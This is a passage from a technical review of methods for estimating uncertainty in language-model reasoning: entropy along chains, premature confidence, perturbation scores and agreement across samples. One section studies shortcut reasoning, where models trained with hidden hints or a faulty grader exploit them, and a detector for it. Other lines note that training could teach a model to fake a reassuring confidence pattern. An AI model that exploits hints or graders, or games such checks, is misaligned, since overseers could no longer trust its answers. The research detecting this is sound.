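Many chains whose entropy never rises are wrong. The error rate among these monotone chains was 31.2% in the main experiment, 6.8% on the full GSM8K and 36.3% on MATH. In the main experiment, rejecting all non-monotone chains would have lowered the error rate only from 37.0% to 31.2%. The criterion can't catch the incorrect chain in the price example, because its entropy falls once and never rises. A chain that gives the same wrong answer from start to finish also passes.

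The 22-point gap in the main experiment is probably too high. The same model got about 90% of the full benchmark right but only 63% of the 300 problems. Random sampling can't explain a difference that large, so something else about the runs probably differed. Three more runs of 300 problems gave gaps of 5.2, 8.3 and 13.8 points.

The total fall in entropy did not predict correctness. It was slightly larger on average for wrong answers (0.68 nats) than for correct ones (0.59), which Zhao attributes to reasoning chains that converge quickly on a wrong answer. The number of times entropy rose was more informative. On MATH, accuracy fell from 63.7% with no rises to 43.4% with one, 24.2% with two and 9.7% with three or more.

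Following the entropy along the chain did only slightly better than measuring it at the end. When the system accepted 73.7% of answers, accuracy was 68.8% using monotone chains and 65.2% using the entropy of the sampled answers after the last step. But averaged over all coverage levels, the two methods had almost the same risk (0.311 and 0.313), and preferring shorter chains did as well (0.310). At 73.7% coverage, using agreement among three complete chains gave 70.6% accuracy and took about 830 tokens per problem, compared with about 1,500 for Zhao's method.

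Zhao also measured how well the average token probability within a step predicts the final result. The calibration error of this measure rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. Only a few dozen problems had an eighth step, and these were probably harder than average, so the increase may be due more to the difficulty of the problems than to the step's position in the chain.

### Confidence that comes too early

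If a model gives the same provisional answer before and after its reasoning, the reasoning may not have contributed to the answer. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) cut each reasoning chain at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length. At each point, they sampled several provisional answers and recorded the share that matched the chain's final answer.

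They then computed the Spearman rank correlation between this share and the position in the chain. The correlation is 1 if the share rises at every point and close to 0 if it has no trend. They classed chains below 0.4 as prematurely confident. The measure can mislead because it depends on the order of the values and ignores their level. A share that rises steadily from 95% to 99% scores 1, even though the model had committed before it started. If the share instead varies around 30% without a trend, the chain scores near 0 and is classed as prematurely confident when the model had not committed.

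The researchers generated chains with two 32-billion-parameter models on four benchmarks, and OpenAI's o3-mini checked the chains for logical flaws. These were the average numbers of flaws per chain:

| Benchmark | Premature confidence | Gradual confidence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 | 2.8 |
| LSAT (law school admission test) | 5.84 | 4.36 | 1.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 | 1.1 |
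| MuSR (multi-step stories) | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.1 |

The link between premature confidence and flawed reasoning is strong on common-sense questions but weak on science questions and multi-step stories. On CSQA, it also held among chains with correct answers. At a threshold of 0.5, 12.5% of the prematurely confident chains contained a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the others. Premature confidence can therefore be a sign of poor reasoning even when the answer is right, so it shouldn't be read simply as a warning of a wrong answer.

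The flaw labels may contain errors. One question asks which idea James, who thinks of criminal justice as a computer program, might not like. The model reasoned that he would probably favour the "control model" and answered "manual". Gai and colleagues say this answer contradicts the reasoning, but as they quote it, the two are consistent, because the question asks what James would dislike.

They also used premature confidence as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many solutions and training makes the better ones more likely. The researchers measured provisional answers at six points and subtracted a penalty from each solution's reward signal:

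$$P = \eta \sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k c_k, \qquad w = (0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.1,\ -0.1,\ -0.3,\ -0.5)$$

Here $c_k$ is the share of provisional answers at point $k$ that are correct, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $c_k$ rises steadily from 0 to 1, the sum is −0.7, which is a bonus. The weights add up to zero, so a constant $c_k$ gives no penalty or bonus, whether it is 0.1 or 0.9.

The largest gain was on Countdown, a puzzle where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With a 3-billion-parameter model on the harder version, accuracy rose from 19.1% under ordinary training to 61.1%, and the share of chains with a flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. On the easier version, accuracy rose only from 79.2% to 81.4%. On science questions, three models gained between 2.9 and 5.8 points. On the 2025 AIME, the share of problems a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 64 attempts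 rose from 36.7% to 43.3%, a difference of only two problems out of 30.

Discouraging early commitment accounts for only part of these gains. Because $c_k$ counts correct answers, the signal also gives partial credit to wrong solutions that reach the right answer at an intermediate step. When the researchers applied the penalty only to correct solutions, the gain on hard Countdown fell from 42 points to 24.

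Training on the signal could also make it worse at detecting errors, because a model might learn to produce a gradual rise whether or not its reasoning is sound. The drop in flaws suggests that the model here did not just learn to produce that rise, but Zhao lists such training as an open question for monotone entropy. The problem may matter more in stronger systems. Before any reinforcement learning, the share of prematurely confident chains on chemistry questions rose with model size across three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

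### Detecting shortcuts

A model may commit early because it has found the answer somewhere other than in the problem. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, call this shortcut reasoning and created three versions of it in models of 3 to 4 billion parameters:

- **Explicit hint:** the prompt claimed that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain value, which was the correct one.
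- **Hidden hint:** the researchers trained the model on problems that contained the answer in disguise, for example as the question's number.
- **Faulty grader:** they trained the model with a grader that accepted some wrong answers, such as any number divisible by 5.

A chain counted as a shortcut if its answer passed only because of the hint or the faulty grader. The researchers' method, ConfLens, measures confidence after each step and takes the area under the resulting curve, so early confidence gives a high score. To measure confidence, it inserts markers that end the reasoning and open the answer, then computes the entropy of the next token. This takes one pass per step and no sampling.

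Shortcut chains did tend to be confident earlier. On mathematics, the AUROC for telling them from faithful chains was between 0.78 and 0.95 across the models and settings. On programming questions it was between 0.64 and 0.77, perhaps because longer answers are harder to assess, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. GPT-4o, which read the written reasoning for signs of a shortcut, did worse than ConfLens in mathematics. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was between 0.59 and 0.66, compared with 0.73 to 0.95 for ConfLens, so uncertainty can help detect shortcuts that are hard to spot in the text.

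But ConfLens detects where an answer came from, and the answers in the two hint settings were correct. The experiment did not test whether the score separates quick, correct reasoning from mistakes that don't come from exploiting a hint, such as assuming that equal percentage changes cancel.

### Length as a rival explanation

Models tend to write more on problems they get wrong, so a score may predict errors only because it tracks the length of the chain. *U-Space* measured how much this matters for three open reasoning models on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The number of generated tokens alone had an average AUROC of 0.686, compared with 0.673 for token entropy averaged over the chain and 0.678 for semantic entropy.

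The researchers then sorted the outputs into ten groups of similar length and calculated AUROC within each group. The AUROC for length fell to 0.524, close to chance. For average entropy it fell only to 0.659, so most of entropy's predictive value did not come from length. For TokUR, which estimates uncertainty by slightly changing the model's weights, it fell from 0.696 to about 0.60. An uncertainty score that does better than entropy in an ordinary test may do worse when outputs have similar lengths.

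Zhao's method has the same weakness, because a longer chain gives entropy more chances to rise. Zhao found that monotone chains were still linked to correct answers after adjusting for length, but only weakly (a partial correlation of 0.18). A score based on length can also favour the wrong chain, as in the price problem, where "the changes cancel" is much shorter than working out both percentages.

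*U-Space* also introduces a score of its own, the U-Lens. It uses the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates how a change in the model's hidden state would affect the words the model is likely to produce later. The researchers collected words that express doubt or certainty and used the lens to find the matching directions in the hidden state. The directions cover ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. Unlike the probes that detect planted errors, the method does not need labelled examples. The score combines two parts:

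$$S(r) = A(h_{\text{end}}) \times \bar{H}(r)$$

Here $A(h_{\text{end}})$ measures how strongly the hidden state at the end of the reasoning points towards doubt, and $\bar{H}(r)$ is the average token entropy over chain $r$.

The U-Lens had an average AUROC of 0.711, compared with 0.673 for entropy alone, and the advantage remained when lengths were similar (0.692 and 0.659). The improvement is consistent but modest. Adding the doubt directions to the hidden state during generation could make the model hesitate, which suggests they affect its behaviour. The lens would have little to detect if a model showed no internal signs of doubt about a false step.

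Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ChainUQ*, add information about whether the steps support one another. A small trained network first estimates confidence from the hidden states of the whole response, with extra weight on the conclusion. A second language model then judges whether each step has support in the source text, follows from earlier steps and helps to establish the conclusion. A final component adjusts the original confidence, aiming for

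$$\hat{s} \approx P(\text{correct} \mid s, u)$$

where $s$ is the first estimate and $u$ is the evidence about the steps, which includes token-level uncertainty as well as the second model's judgements.

Yu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 3.1% in AUROC over earlier methods and a relative reduction of up to 45% in calibration error. That gain would raise an AUROC of 0.80 to about 0.825, so the method seems to improve calibration more than ranking. Unlike entropy, it also depends on the second model detecting false steps.

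### Disturbing the model

Token entropy can be high even when there is no error, because a model may have several good ways to phrase a sentence. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a puzzle about footballers who swap positions. Alice, the right midfielder, trades places with Claire, but Llama-3.1-8B wrote that Claire was now the left midfielder, giving the wrong word "left" a probability of 0.773. Later it began a sentence with "At", which had a probability of only 0.252 because "After" and "Now" would have worked just as well. A score based on token probability therefore flags "At" and misses "left".

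The researchers' alternative is to disturb the input slightly and observe which probabilities change. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before any further processing. They added a small amount of random noise to every embedding in the question and response, repeated this 20 times, and measured how much the log-probability of each token varied:

$$\mathrm{Pert}(x_t) = \mathrm{Var}_{\varepsilon}\big[\log P(x_t \mid \tilde{H}_{1:t-1})\big]$$

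Here $\tilde{H}_{1:t-1}$ denotes the disturbed embeddings of the tokens before $x_t$. In the football example, a disturbance lowered the probability of "left" from 0.773 to 0.696 and raised that of "right", the correct word, from 0.222 to 0.295. The probability of "At" barely changed.

A second version replaces the noise with a shift of all the embeddings in the direction that makes the whole response less likely, then measures how much each token's probability drops. It worked better in most tests and added about 0.3 seconds to a response that took nearly 13 seconds to generate.

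For each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the researchers took 300 MATH responses and 300 logic responses that contained an error. They checked how often the first wrong sentence was among the 10% of sentences with the highest uncertainty on each score, which would happen about 10% of the time by chance. For Llama on MATH, the rate was 45% for the calculated disturbance, 27% for TokUR and 20% for token entropy. In the other five combinations of model and dataset, it was 34% to 42% for the calculated disturbance and 13% to 25% for entropy. For two newer models on GPQA, it was 32% and 36% for the calculated disturbance and 18% and 28% for entropy.

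This is some of the best evidence that a model's internals can indicate where a natural error begins, even when the model gives the wrong word a high probability. Still, more than half of the first errors were outside the marked sentences. The scores only rank sentences within a single response, and Wen and colleagues do not treat them as comparable between responses. Every response in this test also contained an error, so another method must first establish that a response is suspect.

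They tried such a combination on questions where repeated samples disagreed. GPT-5.6 inspected the sentences with the highest scores and suggested corrections, and the original model revised its answer. For Llama on 100 precalculus problems, majority voting gave 43% accuracy. Inspecting the top 10% of sentences raised this to 51% when they were ranked by the calculated disturbance and 44% when they were ranked by entropy. But if every sample repeats the same mistake, the question would never be inspected.

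The method was also weak at detecting false claims in celebrity biographies, where its AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.68. A method that compares several samples reached 0.78 to 0.89.

### Misconceptions that withstand pressure

Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, disturb the hidden states and measure how much force it takes to change the answer. They first use the Jacobian lens to find which word the last ten layers most often favour just before the model answers. They then push the hidden states towards or away from that word, with strengths from 0.01 to 0.50 of the states' own size, until the answer's meaning changes. The smallest strength that changes it is the causal robustness margin:

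$$\alpha^{*}(x) = \min\{\,|\alpha| : \text{the answer to } x \text{ changes under a push of strength } \alpha\,\}$$

A small margin should indicate a fragile answer that is more likely to be wrong. Across three models and five sets of short questions, wrong answers had smaller margins on average, and the margin's AUROC ranged from 0.558 to 0.751.

The margin alone was often worse than token entropy, but combining the two usually helped. For Gemma-3-12B on trivia, for example, AUROC rose from 0.783 to 0.808. The exception was medical exam questions, where the combination did slightly worse than entropy alone for all three models.

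The method largely failed on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. The margin's AUROC was between 0.573 and 0.579. Token entropy was even closer to chance, at 0.500 to 0.538, and combining them reached at most 0.576. For Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, the average margin of wrong answers on TruthfulQA was larger than that of correct answers on every other dataset. This may be partly because the researchers judged whether an answer had changed differently for TruthfulQA, but it fits their observation that models are often overconfident in misconceptions.

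A training experiment suggests why the margin can't distinguish confident correct answers from confident wrong ones. Komanduri and colleagues trained the models on facts about selected people and things, then asked about them again. When Llama-3.1-8B went from a wrong answer to a correct one, its average margin rose from 0.040 to 0.072. But Qwen's margin also rose, from 0.030 to 0.040, on questions it kept getting wrong, and by a similar amount on questions about subjects left out of the training.

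The belief that equal percentage changes cancel may be as hard to dislodge as a common misconception. This is a guess, because these tests used short answers and did not disturb individual steps in a reasoning chain.

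## Agreement and semantic entropy across repeated samples

Sampling several chains and comparing their answers can reveal uncertainty that a score from one chain misses. If ten chains for the price problem give 80 six times and 75 four times, the entropy of the answers is about 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of one bit for two answers. The most common answer is wrong, but the high entropy is a clear warning. If all ten chains give 80, the entropy is zero even though the answer is still wrong.

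Agreement and semantic entropy can therefore detect errors only when wrong chains reach different answers from one another or from the correct chains. More samples don't help if this condition fails. A model that reaches 80 with probability 0.6 will give ten 80s in a row only about 0.6% of the time, but with probability 0.95 it will do so about 60% of the time. Extra samples show more precisely how the model's answers are distributed, but they add no information about the price.

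### Errors that every sample repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the case where the condition fails completely. They had models answer each question once by always choosing the most probable token, then 15 more times with random sampling. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all the other answers had the same meaning, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

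They then tested how well several scores separate each kind of error from correct answers, using equal numbers of both kinds. These were the AUROC values for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (ten samples) | 0.882 | 0.461 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.819 | 0.633 |
| P(True) | 0.763 | 0.625 |
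| Hidden-state probe | 0.925 | 0.792 |

Semantic entropy did similarly badly in another test across four models and two datasets. Its AUROC was between 0.363 and 0.543 on self-consistent errors, compared with between 0.821 and 0.923 on inconsistent ones. Part of this drop follows from how self-consistent errors are defined. The researchers selected them because they did not vary across samples, so their semantic entropy is close to zero. Some correct answers vary a little and look more uncertain than these errors, which is how the AUROC can fall below 0.5.

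The results for the other scores are more informative, because the definition of self-consistent errors doesn't involve token probabilities or hidden states. All of those scores did worse on self-consistent errors. An error that the model repeats across samples seems to resemble a correct answer inside the model as well.

Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If that trend continues, agreement checks will miss a growing share of errors.

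A model might repeat an error because it never learned the right answer. To test for errors that ignorance doesn't explain, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly. They then asked the same questions in a slightly different setting, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and collected the ones the model now got wrong. Between 10% and 40% of these errors were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. This happened with both token probability and semantic entropy as the measure of certainty.

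A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used 56 prompts and found a similar range, 9% to 43%. The same confident errors also recurred across groups of prompts more often than chance would predict. When certainty was measured by semantic entropy, the overlap on one dataset was 13% to 27%, compared with 4% to 10% for random sets of errors of the same size. The models could answer the same questions correctly in another setting, so sampling repeatedly from one prompt can make a model look more consistent than it is.

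The training that turns a base model into a chat assistant seems to make repeated errors more common. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. The tuned versions made 10 to 35 times as many errors with an average token probability of at least 0.95. When the researchers sampled ten new answers to each of these questions, the tuned model gave the same false answer every time in 68.4% of cases. The AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for tuned ones.

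The tuned models received their questions in a chat format, which could explain some of the difference. When Huang and colleagues gave three of them plain prompts instead, those models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models.

These studies all focus more on short factual answers than on reasoning steps. A long calculation has more places to go wrong than the recall of a name, so wrong reasoning chains might disagree with each other more often than wrong factual answers do.

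### High agreement on hard questions

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The participants drew 50 samples per question on AIME mathematics problems and four-option science questions from GPQA Diamond. Agreement among the samples predicted whether the most common answer was correct in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but only weakly, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59.

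On GPQA, the largest model agreed with itself most but was no more accurate. The table includes GPT-4.1 mini three times because different participants ran the comparison of prompts and the comparison of models:

| Comparison | Model and prompt | Average agreement | Most common answer wrong | Cases with agreement of 0.8 or more | Wrong among those cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | GPT-4.1 mini, no examples or reasoning instruction | 0.80 | 48% | 59% | 39% |
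| Prompts | GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 0.79 | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| Models | GPT-4.1 mini, no examples or reasoning instruction | 0.82 | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| Models | GPT-4.1, no examples or reasoning instruction | 0.89 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

For GPT-4.1, accepting only answers with at least 80% agreement would have lowered the error rate only slightly, from 52% to 48%. For the mini model with step-by-step prompting, the same rule would have lowered it from 42% to 28%. Agreement was therefore more useful in the condition where the model reasoned, although 28% is still far too high for a system that accepts answers without checking them.

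Some of the agreement had little to do with the content of the answers. Ding reordered the options of 48 questions and sampled again. The mini model chose the same content under every order on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1 did so on 56%. Both models also tended not to choose option D, whatever it contained. Repeated samples can agree because the model is biased toward a position in the list, and fifty samples with the same order will not reveal that bias.

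The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. In a smaller rerun with fixed versions, GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement than the mini model (0.89 versus 0.82) at the same accuracy, but the rerun had too few questions to confirm that GPT-4.1's agreement was a worse guide to correctness. Some GPQA questions may also have a wrong answer key, in which case agreement on the correct answer would be marked as an error.

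Majority voting lowers accuracy when the most common answer is wrong. If a model answers the price problem with 80, which is wrong, with probability 0.6 and with 75, which is right, with probability 0.4, a single sample is right 40% of the time, but a majority vote among 64 samples is right only about 5% of the time. Bahuguna tested two models on all of GPQA Diamond and found that a vote among 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B.

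Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting greatly improved accuracy on a minority of questions. The count of harmed questions includes even tiny losses, so it measures how common the effect is, not how large. Llama was also barely better than guessing, so wrong majorities are unsurprising.

High agreement did not reliably indicate a correct answer. When at least three quarters of the samples agreed, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Llama did slightly better, at 30.4%, when fewer than half of its samples agreed. Bahuguna also tried a rule that accepted an answer if at least six of eight samples agreed and otherwise took a vote among 64. This used fewer samples than always voting among 64, and its accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points.

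### Where wrong agreement comes from

Samples can agree on a wrong answer because the model assigns it a high probability on that question. If the wrong answer is 80 and the model gives it with probability 0.9, about nine in ten independent samples will be 80. Samples might also agree more than this probability alone predicts, for example because the wording of a shared prompt affects them all.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, separated these sources using data from several runs, each a batch of samples for one question. They set one run aside and estimated from the others how often the model gives each answer. They then simulated runs in which every sample was an independent draw at those rates. Finally, they compared agreement in the simulated and real runs where the most common answer was wrong:

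$$\phi = \frac{\text{average agreement in simulated wrong runs}}{\text{average agreement in real wrong runs}}$$

A $\phi$ of 1 means that a fixed preference for certain answers accounts for all the agreement. If real wrong runs have an average agreement of 0.9 and simulated ones reach 0.72, $\phi$ is 0.8.

On Ding's GPT-4.1 data, $\phi$ was between 0.81 and 0.93 for GPQA and between 0.59 and 0.78 for AIME. It was close to 1 on both benchmarks for five open models that Zhang and colleagues sampled themselves. The GPT-4.1 values may fall short of 1 because of how the participants collected the data. Each participant wrote a different prompt, so the model's preferences could shift from run to run, and a simulation that allowed for such shifts more than accounted for the shortfall on AIME. The open models all answered under one fixed procedure, so the difference between their results and GPT-4.1's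 could come from either the models or the procedure.

This suggests that when a system repeats a single prompt, most agreement on wrong answers comes from the model's stable preference for them, which further samples will only confirm. The method measures how strong the preference is but doesn't explain why the model has it.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Althoubi tested whether reasoning strengthens these preferences. Qwen3 models have a "thinking" mode that users can switch on or off, so Althoubi could compare each model with itself and rule out differences in training or size. The main comparison used the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions on five benchmarks, with eight samples for each of 1,171 problems.

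Its main measure is the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the samples for one problem are the same. If a problem has $n$ wrong answers, of which $n_a$ are the particular answer $a$, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose six of eight samples are wrong, with three giving 80, two giving 100 and one giving 125. The numerator is $3 \times 2 + 2 \times 1 + 1 \times 0 = 8$ and the denominator is $6 \times 5 = 30$, so the index is $8/30$, or about 0.27. It would be 1 if all six wrong answers were the same and 0 if they were all different. Unlike agreement, the index excludes the correct samples, so it measures only how concentrated the errors are.

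The average index rose with thinking switched on in all ten comparisons:

| Benchmark | 8B, thinking off | 8B, thinking on | 32B, thinking off | 32B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
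| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

On the mathematics benchmarks, the models also produced fewer distinct answers with thinking on than with it off. The 8-billion-parameter model gave 339 distinct answers across MATH-500 with thinking on and 522 with it off. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the models used every available option in both modes, but with thinking on, more of their wrong answers fell on the same options.

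The direction of the effect is better established than its size. If thinking made no difference and the comparisons were independent, all ten would show a rise by chance about one time in a thousand. The comparisons are not fully independent, because they share the same problems and involve only two models. Four of the ten confidence intervals include zero.

The selection of problems could also have biased the comparison. The thinking mode makes fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones may come from problems with an especially tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on problems where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. One comparison had too few such problems, but the index rose in the other nine.

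Reasoning also makes these concentrated errors matter less often. Voting is most likely to fail when fewer than half the samples are correct, which happened on an average of 36.9% of problems with thinking off and 13.6% with it on. The share fell most in mathematics and least on GPQA, where it went from 47.0% to 33.9% for the smaller model.

The two effects roughly cancel out in the overall benefit of voting. Althoubi compared four reasoning models with four non-reasoning ones on MATH-500, counting the two modes of each Qwen3 model separately. In both groups, voting over eight samples instead of using one removed about a quarter of the errors. On difficult problems with at least one correct sample, voting found the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for non-reasoning models. This fits the idea that concentrated errors make voting worse, but there were too few such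 problems for a firm conclusion.

All the models in the study have public weights and at most 32 billion parameters. Eight samples also give only a rough measure of strong preferences, because a model that gives the same answer 95% of the time will produce eight identical answers about two times in three. The size of the effect may differ in larger models or with more samples.

### How agreement can remain useful

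Welch and colleagues found that agreement ranked answers better with reasoning on three of their four datasets, which seems to conflict with more concentrated errors. Althoubi found that agreement ranked answers slightly less well with thinking on, but the AUROC was still high:

| Model and benchmarks | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, MATH-500 | 0.952 | 0.918 |
| 8B, other four benchmarks | 0.869 | 0.805 |
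| 32B, MATH-500 | 0.956 | 0.939 |
| 32B, other four benchmarks | 0.893 | 0.830 |

Welch and colleagues compared answers given directly with answers given after a chain of reasoning. Althoubi's experiment is closer to a comparison between short and long reasoning, because Qwen3 still writes steps with thinking off, using about 1,400 tokens per problem on average, compared with about 6,300 with thinking on.

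This difference may explain how both results could be right. A direct answer is only a few tokens long, so sampling has little chance to expose a doubtful step. When the model writes out a chain of reasoning, an uncertain choice near the start can lead to different answers across samples, which lowers agreement. Much longer reasoning might then lead more of the wrong chains to the same wrong answer. No experiment discussed here tests all three cases on one model.

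Reasoning can make a model's samples more likely to agree when they are wrong, while agreement remains useful for detecting errors. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong without reasoning, and all samples give the same wrong answer on four of them. With reasoning, it gets 15 wrong, and all samples give the same wrong answer on three. The share of errors with full agreement rises from 10% to 20%. But a system that accepts only unanimous answers would accept three wrong answers instead of four, and it would still reject the other 12 because the samples disagree.

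The answer format also limits how well any score can do. On a multiple-choice test, some correct answers are lucky guesses, and a score based on the model's output can't distinguish them from unlucky ones. Althoubi assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. If its accuracy is $a$ and a guess succeeds with probability $c$, it knows a fraction

$$K = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

of the answers. A perfect score would rank every known answer above every error, but it would rank a lucky guess above an error only half the time. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

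$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\max} = \frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

Gemma-3-12B had an accuracy of 0.386 on GPQA, where a guess is right a quarter of the time. The formula gives $K = 0.181$ and a maximum AUROC of about 0.735. Agreement across the model's samples reached an AUROC of 0.605, which is poor, but less so compared with 0.735 than with 1. Agreement may therefore appear to work better for one model than for another only because that model guesses less.

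### Attempts to improve on agreement

Althoubi tested seven ways of giving confident samples more weight in a vote, using eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations beat plain majority voting after correcting for the number of tests. Without the correction, only five gave a statistically significant result, when chance alone would produce about 14. The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in only 56.3% of cases.

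Answer probability is a particularly unreliable weight. The reversal that Althoubi reports for the 8-billion-parameter model comes from a linear formula that combined six signals to predict correct answers. The coefficient for answer log-probability was 0.129 with thinking off and −0.176 with it on. For the 32-billion-parameter model, both coefficients were negative. These coefficients measure what answer probability adds to a formula that already includes agreement, so a negative value doesn't mean that answer probability alone would rank wrong answers above correct ones.

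The combined formula did not improve on agreement either. Across the four benchmarks that Althoubi had not used to fit it, its AUROC averaged 0.0003 below that of agreement alone. Its probabilities also transferred badly between model families. A formula fitted on Gemma-3 ranked answers from Olmo-3 nearly as well as one fitted on Olmo-3 itself (AUROC of 0.837 versus 0.870), but its calibration error was 0.343 instead of 0.097. A threshold chosen for one family could therefore accept far too many wrong answers from another.

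Combining agreement with uncertainty from within the reasoning chain looks slightly more promising. *How Language Models Fail* compares ways to predict which GPQA questions a majority vote will get wrong. It scores them by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when a method finds more of the failures with fewer false alarms. Agreement scored about 0.78, compared with 0.42 for uncertainty within a single chain. Combining the two added 0.026 to 0.045 for the three models tested, but the individual gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

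Another option is to test a chain by resampling part of it instead of repeating the whole question. Bahuguna describes experiments by Iwase and colleagues, who cut chains partway through and had reasoning models generate the rest again. Correct chains led back to their original answers more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.80. This could help choose between chains that give different answers to the same question. Bahuguna found no useful difference in answer probability between such chains.

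Using a second model avoids relying on one model's preferences. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues used this in a detector. They gave the question and answer to a second model, trained a probe on that model's hidden states, and combined its score with that of a probe on the original model:

$$s = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{original}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{second}}$$

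The weight $\lambda$ was chosen on separate validation data. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, the method raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.792 to 0.866. The method needs only one pass through the second model, but both probes must be trained on labelled answers.

The benefit of adding a second model depends on which model is used. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on the same kind of error. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama raised it to 0.845, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama raised it to 0.879. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen as the second model, the best weight on the original probe was zero, so the original model's hidden states added nothing useful.

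A second model helps less if both models have learned the same mistake. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option between 50% and 71% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, the expected rate would be 27% to 38%. The excess was statistically clear for two of the three Claude models. All four models were wrong on six of the questions, although the answer key may be wrong for at least some of those.

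The problem also appears in later models and persists when questions are reworded. Bahuguna cites a test in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. The researchers reworded each question without changing its meaning. For 60% of the errors, agreement across the wordings was still at least 0.8, and in 77.7% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer every time. The two models also shared such errors 3.5 times as often as they would have if their mistakes were independent.

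## The confidence a model states about its own steps

Asking a model for its confidence takes much less compute than measuring agreement, because the model generates a few extra tokens instead of several complete chains. A system can request one number after the answer or a number after every step. Per-step numbers could flag a false step before the model builds on it.

In principle, stated confidence could carry more information than the probability of the answer tokens, which rises whenever the chain makes the answer predictable. The model bases the stated number on everything it has written, including hedges, abandoned attempts and failed checks. After two contradictory calculations, it could assign "80" a probability near 1 and still state a confidence of 60%. But because the stated number is also generated text, the model is likely to give a high one if the chain presents "the changes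 cancel" as settled fact. An attacker's instruction or a planted thought can also change the number.

The wording of the request for confidence seems to matter little for reasoning models. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* compares a plain request, an instruction to think step by step, a request for confidence at each step, and a request for several guesses with a confidence for each. Calibration and accuracy were similar with all four.

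### Confidence at the first wrong step

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) tested whether stated confidence falls when a step goes wrong. Four models worked through mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH in numbered steps. After each step, the model gave its percentage confidence that the step was correct on its own and its "on-track" confidence that every step so far was correct. Each model attempted 400 or 550 problems, eight times per problem.

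Theron kept only the problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its valid attempts, so that the errors came from problems it was able to solve. Claude Opus 5.5 then looked for the earliest wrong step in each of the remaining 3,873 chains. It had a reference solution but not the confidence numbers, and it was told not to count a step as wrong if the step correctly used an earlier wrong result. Of the 2,017 chains with an error, 231 still reached the right answer.

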